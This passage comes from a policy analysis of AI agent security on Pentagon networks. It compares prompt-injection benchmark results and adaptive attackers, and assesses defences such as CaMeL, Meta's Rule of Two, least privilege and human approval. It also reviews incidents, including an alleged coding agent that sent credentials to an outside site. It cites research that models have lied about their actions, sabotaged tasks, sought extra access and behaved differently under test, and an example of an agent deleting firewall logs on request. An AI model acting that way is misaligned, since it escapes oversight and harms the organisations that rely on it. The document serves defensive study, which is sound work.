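By this comparison, the Pentagon may be replacing the models that best resist prompt injection with more vulnerable ones. It is removing Claude from its systems and offers its staff Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic published the comparison and has an interest in the result, and the Pentagon may use other versions of these models with extra safeguards. Asking the replacement suppliers for results on the same benchmark would still be worthwhile.

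Anthropic also reported tests with attackers that adapt. For coding and computer control, it used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that learns which attacks work. Shade practised on the test scenarios themselves, then had 200 attempts at each. Anthropic ran these tests with and without "probes", which check incoming material for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Success without probes | Success with safeguards |
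|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 1 attempt | 0.1% | Not tested |
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 1.0% | Not tested |
| Screen control, Shade | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Web browsing, attacks developed on an older model | 2.64% | 0% |
| Coding, earlier version of Shade | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 56.87% | 12.80% |

In the browsing test, the safeguards also included a second filter that blocks dangerous actions.

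Anthropic considers the coding tests highly permissive to attackers, because a real attacker usually doesn't know the exact setup and risks detection with every attempt. That is a fair description of most criminals, but a hostile state has more patience and can buy access to the same commercial model and practise on it unobserved. It would still have to guess the military's own instructions and filters, so its success rate would probably be lower than in the tests.

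The coding results also depend on which model answered. When one of Anthropic's filters flags a request as possibly involving a cyberattack, the product passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack came through the older model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is encouraging, although the requests that didn't trigger the filter may have contained attacks that were easier to resist. But customers get the whole product, including the older model. A safeguard against one kind of misuse had made another kind easier, which is a good reason to test complete systems.

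### OpenAI, Google and pasted text

OpenAI's results also depend on how the attack arrives. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks through the chat but failed more often against those through tools and outside content. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports the same pattern for a newer model. OpenAI's October figures put GPT-6 Sol at 99.99% robust against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones, which means it failed about 1 in 10,000 times and 1 in 35 times respectively. An agent that reads strangers' emails is exposed to indirect attacks, so a supplier that advertised only the direct figure would badly mislead the supply office.

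*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, tests models on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor says this is the only known benchmark to record a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's newer models. The company benefits from showing that its attacks are the strongest. But if the claim is right, a perfect score on the other benchmarks meant only that their attacks were too weak to succeed against this model.

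A model that does better on prompt injection tests can also get worse in other ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) locates the weakness in text that users paste in. The reason may be that pasted text is part of the user's message, which the model is trained to obey.

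Most work on GenAI.mil appears to involve this kind of text. When a clerk copies a supplier's email into a chat window, the text is no longer marked as someone else's words. As long as the chatbot only writes drafts, the worst result is a misleading draft, but pasting in text this way becomes more dangerous once the model can take actions.

### Why the rates can't be compared directly

The six tests in the table produced rates from 0.07% to 56.87% for the same model without probes. Much of the difference comes from the strength of the attacker. Both coding tests used the same 40 scenarios, but the stronger version of Shade had trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

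The stronger attacker also changed which model looked safer. The earlier version of the attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attacks against Claude Opus 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1. The newer version succeeded in 90.93% of attacks against Opus 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1. A buyer relying on the earlier test would have had good reason to choose Opus 5, which may have been the wrong choice.

The measured success rate also depends on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. The earlier version of Shade succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts on Fable 5.1, but it succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. The rate per attempt helps estimate how often a single hostile email will work, but the share of scenarios is closer to what a commander needs to know about an opponent who can keep trying.

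Results also vary with the task. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed every time in a restricted coding environment. When the model controlled a computer screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. By September the order had reversed, and Fable 5.1 was safest under adaptive attack when controlling a screen and most exposed when coding. Both the models and the attackers had changed, so it is unclear from these figures how much each contributed to the reversal.

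A benchmark may change even when its name stays the same. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a 2.0% attack success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The September card reported 4.8%. Anthropic had meanwhile added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reported, which probably explains most of the rise.

The tests mostly involve commercial work such as coding, office tools and finance. A military agent might read intercepted messages or captured documents, nearly all of them written by an enemy, so rates measured in a simulated office can't be applied to its work. A revision to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly states that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

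### Training models to resist

Developers can train a model on examples of attacks and reward it for continuing with the user's task. People used to write most of the examples, which limited the supply. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to find attacks automatically through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI uses the attacks to make its other models more robust. One reason it gave was that its latest models had "saturated" the common tests, meaning they scored too well for the tests to reveal much.

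OpenAI had already used this approach in a product. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025), internal testing found a new class of attacks on the company's browser agent, and OpenAI released a model trained to resist them. Such training makes a model less likely to follow an injected instruction, but the model may still follow one, and the training works best against attacks that resemble the training examples.

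Public competitions help keep the examples current. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of Gray Swan's contest between late 2025 and August 2026. Reflection, which produced the report, is one of the eight companies the Pentagon chose for its classified networks. It has also entered its Beam model in a three-week public contest with large prizes. Results from that contest would be more useful to the Pentagon than a score on last year's attacks.

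### Filtering what the model reads

A filter examines a document before the model acts on it. The simplest kind blocks known phrases, but David C advises against relying on it because an attacker can reword the same request in endless ways. He is more favourable to techniques that clearly mark outside content as data, which Microsoft found made attacks harder. He still warns buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

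Filters that use AI to recognize injected instructions do better. In both of Anthropic's coding tests, the probes cut attacks' success rate by more than three-quarters, but with them on, the stronger version of Shade still got through at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. If another filter checks the agent's actions, an attack has to get past both. If each filter missed 10% of attacks independently, only 1% would get past both. But an attacker who can practise will look for text that beats both at once, so the real protection is likely to be weaker than that.

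False alarms limit how strict a filter can be. In the example with 100,000 agents, staff receive two million outside documents a day, of which 20 are hostile. A filter that wrongly flagged one harmless document in a thousand would raise about 2,000 false alarms a day. Operators might soon ignore it, as they did the weapon system's intrusion alarm that was always red.

Attackers usually need several tries, and David C points out that failed attempts can reveal them. An agent that suddenly attempts a forbidden command may have read hostile instructions. Defenders can notice this only if the network records what agents do and someone reviews the records. The Pentagon's missing patches mostly don't affect prompt injection, but its weak monitoring makes these attacks harder to detect.

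### Whether the problem can be solved

David C of the NCSC writes that there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never be properly mitigated in the way SQL injection has been, because every current defence tries to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the technology lacks. OpenAI also acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, as The Decoder reported.

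Attack success rates have nevertheless fallen a long way, most clearly when models are compared on the same tests. *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarizes Anthropic's April 2026 results for Claude Mythos Preview. In screen control, single attempts succeeded 0.43% of the time, down from 17.8% for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. In web browsing without safeguards, the rate fell from about 80% to 0.68%. On the September version of Gray Swan's benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 6.5% of the time against Fable 5 and 1.0% against Fable 5.1.

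Some of this progress may be an artefact of the tests. For its September browsing test, Anthropic developed the attacks on an older model, Opus 4.7, and then tried them on newer ones. Attacks made for one model usually work less well on another, so new attacks developed against Fable 5.1 might succeed more often. This is unlikely to explain all of the fortyfold drop, but the stronger version of Shade shows how quickly a better attacker can push the success rate back up.

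An office that used Opus 5 with safeguards would be far better protected against prompt injection in the browser than it could have been a year earlier. It is too strong to say that Opus 5 has solved the problem for browser agents, as The Decoder suggested it might have. Attacks failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios, but that result is still compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2%. In the September test, attackers beat Opus 5 in 7 of 110 browser scenarios without safeguards and in none with them.

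The pessimists and the optimists can both be right, since the success rate of attacks can fall a hundredfold without reaching zero. In the example with 100,000 agents, the rate per hostile document would have to be below about 0.014% for fewer than one attack a year to succeed. At 0.1%, Fable 5.1's rate for single attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, about seven a year would succeed. The AI security policy that Congress ordered has to address prompt injection, and setting a tolerable rate for each use would be more realistic than demanding immunity. The supply office could tolerate seven misleading drafts a year but not seven thefts from its shared drive.

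## Limiting what an AI agent can reach

Some prompt injections will succeed, and the harm they do depends on what the agent can reach. An agent usually works with the permissions of a person or an account. Those permissions roughly match the job on a well-maintained network, but on a neglected one they have often accumulated for years, and the agent gets all of them.

### What the agent inherits

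In the air base's supply office, the agent logs in as the clerk, so it can open the medical records on the shared drive. Several clerks also share one password for the ordering database. If the agent uses it too, nobody can tell its orders from theirs. Nobody labelled the files on the drive by sensitivity, so a filter can't easily keep a sensitive one out of the Friday report.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate co-wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, offers a similar example. An organization gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took these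 actions.

The agencies, which include the Pentagon's National Security Agency, advise organizations never to give agents broad access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Yet the agents that staff build on GenAI.mil may handle controlled unclassified information (CUI). The advice isn't binding, and an agent that only drafts documents is arguably low-risk. But CUI is harder to defend as non-sensitive, so the Pentagon seems to have gone further than one of its own agencies recommends.

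### Flaws that arrive with the agent

If the supply office switched off the agent, the weaknesses that came with it would disappear, but the open drive and the shared password would remain.

Tool connectors are one source of new flaws. A connector is a small program that passes the model's commands to another system, such as the ordering database, and it needs its own login. An attacker who steals that login can reach the system without fooling the model. Connectors also send text back to the model. The allied agencies warn that models more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and that attackers may publish malicious tools under names similar to those of real ones.

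Some agents store notes from one task to the next, and hostile text can get into those notes. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) explains that a planted rule may come back in a later session looking like the agent's own trusted guidance. If the rule arrived by email, deleting the email at that point does no good because the rule is already in the notes.

Agents also depend on outside services, such as the company that hosts the model or a search tool, and a break-in at any of these may spread to the office.

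Repairing the inherited flaws is slow, but it protects the base from human intruders too. The office can avoid many of the new flaws simply by choosing an agent with no memory and few connectors.

### When harmless facts combine

An agent can also reveal a secret that no single file contains. Suppose the shared drive holds an order for cold-weather tyres, a dental schedule with one squadron's check-ups moved forward, and a request for hotel rooms near a Norwegian airfield. Each item is unclassified, but together they suggest where the squadron is going and roughly when, which may well be secret. American classification rules address this problem, known as aggregation or compilation, by letting officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone.

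Someone still has to notice the connection. A supply clerk has no reason to read dental schedules, but an agent searching the whole drive might read all three documents within a minute. The number of possible combinations also grows much faster than the number of documents. Twenty documents make 190 pairs, while 2,000 make almost two million. The agent is allowed to read each document, so every access check passes. If it writes the connection into the Friday report, the office has secret information in an unlabelled file on an unclassified network, even though no attacker was involved.

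An attacker who controls the agent could ask it for a conclusion instead of stealing thousands of files and studying them. The allied agencies mention that an agent system becomes an attractive target because it gathers documents, requests and access keys in one place.

The best remedy is probably to limit which collections one agent may combine, for instance by giving it access to parts records but not personnel schedules. This makes the agent less useful, since much of its purpose is to combine sources. Filtering the reports is difficult because the filter would need a list of the secrets, which can't be stored on an unclassified network.

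### Narrow permissions and separate identities

Least privilege means giving each user or program only the access its task needs. The supply office's agent could be limited to reading one folder of maintenance spreadsheets, looking up stock levels, and preparing orders without placing them. A successful prompt injection might then expose the stock levels but not the medical records.

The allied agencies recommend giving every agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys, instead of a borrowed login. The database can then give the agent less access than the clerk, and the logs can record their actions separately. The agencies also want credentials that expire when the job is done, a register of approved agents, and a new permission check for every request. Agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges.

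Narrow permissions don't prevent misuse of whatever access remains. An agent that has to place orders can still place a bad one.

Limiting what agents can reach mainly takes staff time, because people have to decide what each agent needs. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of 100,000 agents, the job would take one person about eight years. The Pentagon has enough staff to do that. But the reviewers would have to know what is in each folder and who uses each account, and neglected networks often have no record of either. Old software can also make access harder to limit. The ordering database, for example, might only let the office give an agent permission to read everything or to change everything. The office could work around this by placing a small program in front of the database that accepts only questions about stock.

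The Pentagon is still building the identity systems such controls need. In November 2026, the Defense Information Systems Agency was looking for a company to build a prototype for managing identities and access across the department (Mitchell, 2026, *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*). The agency called this capability "the critical first layer" of zero trust.

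### The zero-trust deadline

Zero trust, which checks every request, is the Pentagon's main plan for limiting what anyone inside a network can reach. A 2022 strategy set 91 minimum outcomes, called the target level, for every part of the Pentagon to achieve by September 30, 2027 (DefenseScoop, 2024).

By early 2025, the Pentagon's 58 components had completed 14% of the target-level activities, according to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters*. Col. Gary Kipe, chief of staff of the Pentagon's zero-trust office, said they were "not anywhere close to being done". That work had taken a little over two years, and at the same pace they would reach only about 30% by the deadline. The pace may have picked up since, because large programs often finish many activities together near the end, but 14% is the latest published overall figure.

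The unfinished parts of zero trust include some of those most needed for agents. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon 14% of the way to zero trust compliance* (2025) identified identity management and data tagging as particular challenges. Without tags, a network can't easily indicate to an agent which files are off-limits. The Department of the Air Force's *Office of the Chief Information Officer Conducts Zero Trust Update Deep Dive* also describes governance bottlenecks and unclear criteria for counting an activity as complete, which makes any completion percentage less informative.

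The 2027 date applies to ordinary IT on unclassified and secret networks, according to slides from the DoW CIO (2025). Operational technology, the computers that run machinery such as fuel pumps and power supplies, has a notional date of 2030. Civilian agencies are struggling too. GAO's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026) found that 17 of 22 had not fully followed federal guidance in their zero-trust plans.

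Meeting the deadline wouldn't be enough. In *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks*, Bernstein (2026) writes that after a reported breach of Cloud One, the Air Force's shared cloud platform, experts described zero trust as a moving target.

Zero trust can limit the damage from an agent that misuses its own valid login, though it won't prevent the misuse. Administrators can use microsegmentation, which divides a network into many small zones with a check at each border, so that an agent hijacked in the supply office can't reach the hospital's servers.

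### Isolation and transfers between networks

An agent on a network with no internet connection can't read a stranger's email as it arrives or send files straight to an outside address. Isolation therefore blocks the simplest form of theft, even when the model is easy to fool.

An air gap is less effective against hostile text, because files still have to cross it. If an analyst copies a public report onto the secret network, any passage written to mislead a model comes with it. Ordinary malware scanners look for dangerous code, so they are unlikely to catch such a passage. The agent might then leave something out of a summary or delete a file, and it can do either without an outside connection.

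Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton described a way to control such transfers in Harper (2026), *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*. A corps commander could accept the risk of bringing unchecked data into the corps's own part of SIPRNet, the Pentagon's secret network. The data would have to pass through a security appliance before moving further, to keep what Stanton called "dirty data" out of the wider network. This check would keep a mistake within one unit, but it would stop a prompt injection only if the appliance could detect hostile instructions written in ordinary prose.

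Isolation makes work slower and less convenient. Staff have to bring in new data and model versions, and someone has to host the model inside the isolated system. Isolation takes effort even on a single computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes running a coding agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, as safe but "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

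The Pentagon already has separate classified networks, so a weak network is less of an obstacle to limiting an agent's reach than to other safeguards. But most of the Pentagon's agents are on NIPRNet, which connects to the internet. A supply office could still run its agent in a sandbox that lets it reach only the model, one folder and the stock list.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple way to decide which capabilities to remove. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

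- it processes untrusted material
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three shouldn't work without supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

The supply office's agent has all three, since it reads suppliers' emails, searches the drive and places orders. The office could restrict it to emails from trusted senders, disconnect it from the drive, or have it draft orders for the clerk to place. The last option probably reduces the agent's usefulness least, provided the clerk reads the orders.

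The rule is unusually suitable for a weak network because staff can apply it without measuring how easily a model is fooled, and removing a capability doesn't depend on patching anything. Deciding whom to trust is harder. Chang and colleagues point out that an attacker who compromises a trusted source may evade defences based on where text came from. For example, if an attacker takes over a supplier's email account, the messages still come from a trusted sender.

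Meta acknowledges that an agent can follow the rule and still give misleading answers, and that users may confirm a warning without reading it. Memory creates another gap, because an agent could store an instruction from hostile text it reads on Monday, when it can't access the drive, and act on it on Tuesday, when it can. Each session on its own would appear to satisfy the rule.

It can also be hard to tell what counts as sensitive. The naval headquarters' agent reads public reports and sends email, so it seems to have only two properties. But its instructions list the ships that interest the headquarters, and an adversary would want that list.

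### Keeping hostile text away from decisions

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and other institutions introduced in 2025, lets an agent keep more of its capabilities. It separates the model that chooses actions from the model that reads untrusted text.

Suppose the clerk asks the agent to read this week's emails from suppliers and send a list of late parts to the maintenance chief. A "privileged" model receives only that request and writes a short program to fetch the emails, extract the part numbers and dates, and send the list to the chief. Separate software, called the interpreter, runs the program, and a "quarantined" model with no tools reads the emails and extracts the details. If an email contains an instruction to send the contents of the drive to a stranger, the quarantined model may be fooled, but it can only put something strange in the list because the program has no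 step that opens the drive.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that even when the two models are separated, an attacker can tamper with the data that a legitimate step uses. If the clerk asks for a reply to the address given in an email, an attacker who wrote the email can choose that address. CaMeL's interpreter therefore tags every value with its origin and checks a set of rules before each action. One rule might forbid sending anything from the drive to an address that came from an email.

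This protection doesn't depend on whether the model can resist an injection, and developers can add it to commercial models, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). Both features suit the Pentagon, which buys its frontier models from suppliers.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested the design on groups of agents in which a lead agent gives work to specialists. The researchers ran 949 attacks for each model and setting.

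| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | Each agent uses CaMeL | CaMeL also protects messages between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The few attacks that beat ordinary CaMeL all crossed from one agent to another. In a demonstration, the researchers hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. The agent that read the database and the lead agent both kept to their plans. But the lead agent included the first agent's summary in its request to a third agent, which treated the hidden instruction as part of its orders and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by sending data and instructions through separate channels. The Pentagon wants agents to work together in planning battles,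 so approving each agent individually wouldn't show that the group is safe.

The zeros call for caution because GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might have worked. They also turned off CaMeL's rules about where data may go, so they tested only how well it protects the agent's plan.

These limits reduce how much work the agent completes. On another set of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so more capable models seem to lose less. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) described the original tests more favourably, reporting that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks with comparable task performance. But when Chang and colleagues generated new cases to cover neglected kinds of attack, CaMeL had the lowest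 attack rate of the defences they tested, at 2.5%, but completed only 27.5% of the tasks, a rate at which few clerks would keep using it.

Imitations of a published security design may protect less than the original. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified "CaMeL-style" control on agents that run computer commands and found almost no change in attack success. Another control, adapted from Progent, cut useful work by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. These results apply only to the adapted versions, but they give buyers good reason to test the actual product rather than rely on the name of its design.

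CaMeL can work on a badly patched network, but it needs good documentation. The privileged model writes its program before it sees any data, so it needs an exact description of what each tool will return. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to their tests. For a fifteen-year-old database with no manual, someone would have to work them out, though only once. The rules about who may see which data require the data to be labeled, and the data on the shared drive isn't. Some jobs also don't fit CaMeL's design. If a supplier sends new ordering instructions, the agent can't follow them, even if the clerk wants it to, because CaMeL prevents untrusted text from deciding what the agent does next.

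### Human approval

Most proposals require a person to approve the riskiest actions. The allied agencies want human approval for any action where a mistake could do serious harm, such as resetting a system or deleting important records. They want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval.

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of limiting an agent's reach to Brazil's armed forces. Agents for office work could look up non-sensitive data and write reports with considerable freedom. Agents at the tactical level could only raise alerts and make suggestions, and a person would control anything that affected a weapon. Nobody has yet built or tested the system.

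People get worse at reviewing an AI agent's requests as they handle more of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent and decided whether to approve its commands. Once in each session, the researchers replaced a request with an obviously dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, blocking about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. In ordinary use, Anthropic's customers approve 97% of the agent's requests.

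An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers let through. The testers stopped only 6 that it missed, so adding the testers to the check would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

Anthropic sells the automated check. Its testers weren't working on their own projects and had little at stake, so a soldier approving a change to a live network might take more care. But a soldier may be tired or under fire, and the decline over a session is a familiar problem with any repetitive check. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems.

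Asking people for fewer, larger decisions would make sense. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. The supply clerk might approve one list of orders a week and never see the agent's database queries.

Having people approve an agent's actions requires little from the network, so it is tempting where other controls are missing. But those people must understand what they are approving and have time to read it. Braga and colleagues suggest measuring how often people overrule the agent and how long they take to decide. If an office approved every request within two seconds, its commander could reasonably conclude that nobody was reading them.

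### Logs and reversal

Good logs help investigators find out what an agent did, and being able to reverse its actions limits how long the damage lasts, but neither prevents the first mistake.

An agent can also damage logs. In another of the allied agencies' examples, an organization gives an agent broad write access so it can install patches. A malicious employee asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs," and it does both. The agencies recommend running agents where they cannot write to logs and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it.

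Storing an agent's records is a smaller problem than reviewing them, because they are long and repetitive and someone has to find the one odd action among thousands of normal ones. Militaries already have trouble spotting odd activity on their networks, as the test team that worked unnoticed for weeks showed. Even if the old database logs nothing, sending the agent's own records to a separate, well-kept server would let investigators see what the agent asked for, though not always what the database did.

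An AI agent can't undo some actions, such as emailing a stranger. An Australian's AI assistant booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, and then could not reverse it, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). Reversing other actions depends on recent backups and on somebody who knows how to restore the system. Letting an agent make changes is therefore risky on an old server that nobody dares to restart.

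### Treating an agent as an insider

Armed forces already have programs that monitor people with authorized access. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that similar programs should cover AI models on government networks. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and at the AI Policy Network.

Pistillo and colleagues start from the official definition, in which an insider has authorized access and uses it, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. The definition doesn't require malice, so an agent that leaks a file by mistake could fit. In research settings, models have also sabotaged tasks, lied about their actions and secretly tried to gain more access, though Pistillo and colleagues caution that models won't necessarily behave this way in real use. But most existing rules refer to "a person"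 or "personnel", so an insider-threat program that follows them to the letter may not cover a model at all.

Much insider-threat practice also applies to AI agents. Security staff can monitor an agent's activity on classified networks, test it before granting access, keep checking it afterwards, and withdraw access when it does something alarming. They can watch an agent more closely than a person, because recording every command it issues raises fewer privacy concerns.

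Some safeguards against insiders depend on the insider being human. Background investigators look at debts, foreign contacts and past conduct, and a model has no equivalent history. Fear of prison deters many people from leaking, but there is no reason to expect it to restrain a model. Managers can sometimes prevent harm by talking to an employee who seems to be in trouble. Thousands of agents may run on one model and share its flaws, so many could cause harm at once, which is unlikely with employees. A clearance can last for years because people change slowly, but a supplier may replace a model within months.

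Pistillo and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the two kinds of risk "functionally indistinguishable". Their practical advice is still sound, because testing, monitoring and revoking access can also be applied to AI agents, provided each agent has its own identity and the logs work.

### Stanton's conditions and the digital copy

In September 2026 Stanton said that people must know how to code and understand ports and protocols, the numbered channels and shared rules that computers use to communicate, before they run an agent on his network. Anyone who lacks these fundamentals, he said, is "not unleashing an agent on a network for which I'm responsible".

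An infantryman could lose his radio link without an attack, a loss Stanton called "an unacceptable risk", according to DefenseScoop. Suppose an agent that defends the network detects unusual traffic on a port and closes that port on a thousand devices. Years earlier, someone had routed a unit's radio traffic through it without documenting the change. Least privilege wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent needed permission to change settings to do its job. An administrator could reopen the port in a minute, but by then the unit might have needed artillery support and been unable to call for it.

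In November, Stanton said the Pentagon must automate configuration changes and use agents in its defence, or it won't keep pace with adversaries who attack with AI. He added that the Pentagon can't do this safely until its networks are simpler and more standard. If every base configures its equipment differently, a change that is harmless at one may cut communications at another. He also warned that zero-trust equipment is hard to operate, and that commands need trained staff before they receive it.

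He suggested using digital twins, working copies of a network where staff can try a change and see what breaks. In the radio example, the agent would close the port on the copy and only a simulated radio would go silent, so nobody would be hurt. The allied agencies similarly recommend testing agents in a sandbox and then widening their access in stages. They also caution that models may behave differently during tests, so good behavior on the copy is only partial evidence of how an agent will behave on the real network.

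A copy is only as accurate as the military's knowledge of the original. If nobody recorded the radio's route, the copy will probably omit it, and the change will pass the trial but fail in the field. Building the copy from observed traffic would catch many undocumented links, but it could miss a backup radio that a unit switches on twice a year. To find such rarely used links, engineers would have to watch the network through several exercises. They would also have to repeat the agent's trial within the 30 days allowed by Hegseth's rule whenever the supplier changed the model.

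## Documented incidents

Public evidence of AI security failures on military networks is limited. The most serious American case depends on anonymous sources, and the company involved denies the allegations. Civilian cases from 2025 and 2026 are much better documented, and several involve Pentagon suppliers.

News coverage often calls all of these cases breaches, but they fall into four kinds:

- A demonstrated flaw is a weakness that researchers have shown to be exploitable, with no known victim.
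- An exposure happens when sensitive data or a login goes somewhere it shouldn't, with no sign yet that anyone has used it.
- A misuse of access happens when a person or agent with some legitimate access uses it, or passes it on, in a way the owner hasn't allowed.
- A confirmed compromise requires confirmation, from the owner or whoever caused the break-in, that a person or agent got into a system without permission.

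One event can go through several of these stages. If the supply clerk gives a personal AI tool the password to the ordering database, that is a misuse of access. It becomes an exposure if the tool sends the password to an outside website, and a compromise if a stranger logs in with it. Authorized tests don't count as incidents, even alarming ones like the test reported in the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems* (2026).

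### The Accenture case

On October 29, 2026, WIRED published a report by Vittoria Elliott about a contractor employed by the consulting firm Accenture who had allegedly connected a Pentagon system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to the summary in *Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026), several intelligence agencies use the system, which runs on NIPRNet and holds controlled unclassified information (CUI).

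WIRED's source said the contractor wanted the agent to write code and start cloud servers, and gave it their own login. The agent then had administrative access and could get around the controls in the normal login process. It saved code into the system on the contractor's behalf. It also needed the internet for its work, and "appears" to have sent the contractor's login, passwords and a map of NIPRNet to a third-party website while online. The agent ran on the network for two months before anyone identified it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Pentagon System to Personal Claude Code Account* (2026).

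WIRED withheld the website's name to avoid putting the system at further risk. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already flagged the site as high risk because a flaw there could let attackers inject instructions into a coding agent and steal credentials. This is the closest any public report comes to describing a prompt injection on a military network. But the agent may have sent the data during its ordinary work, and no one has reported an attacker using the flaw.

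Accenture told WIRED that the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit", and that it had met its legal and contractual obligations. When WIRED pressed it, Accenture did not say who had investigated. Bot Mutiny reports that the company also did not dispute that something people could call an incident had happened. The Pentagon said it does not comment on the status of its networks. Contractors must report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, but WIRED's sources said Accenture did not at first report this one to the government.

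WIRED's account doesn't establish whether the website kept the data, whether the passwords still worked, or whether anyone used them. One source warned that a stranger might now be able to log in unnoticed. It is also unclear which allegations Accenture considers baseless. The company could mean that the contractor never connected the agent, or only that the connection caused no reportable breach.

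The account is detailed, and Accenture's answers don't rule out some kind of incident, so it's plausible that the contractor connected the agent. The claim about the passwords is weaker because WIRED itself hedged it. Both the misuse of access and the exposure remain allegations, and the public evidence doesn't confirm a compromise.

If WIRED's sources are right, the contractor's decision was the first of four failures. The login system let software act as a human administrator, the network let that software send passwords to an outside site, and for two months nobody monitoring the network noticed. A model more resistant to prompt injection would not have fixed any of these failures. The authority to operate (ATO) process wouldn't have helped either, because an official can't assess a tool that nobody has submitted.

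Bot Mutiny also mentions an older kind of negligence, by an Accenture contractor. In early October, according to a Reuters report cited by WIRED, the FBI found that the contractor had failed to patch a flaw, which gave the hacking group ShinyHunters access to details of thousands of FBI employees. The FBI removed the contractor. The evidence of harm is much stronger than in the Claude Code case.

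### Staff and public chatbots

Staff can also expose data without giving an agent access, by typing it into a public chatbot. In January 2025, Bloomberg News reported that Pentagon employees had used the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on their work computers for at least two days before the Pentagon moved to block it. The report didn't establish what they typed, so data exposure is possible but unconfirmed. The safeguard that failed was the blocking of unapproved websites.

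A clearer example comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect federal networks. Politico reported in January 2026 that its acting head had uploaded unclassified contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. Automated alerts detected the uploads, so monitoring worked better there than it allegedly did in the Accenture case. The agency said that his use of ChatGPT was short and limited and that he had permission. That exception weakened the rule meant to keep such documents internal.

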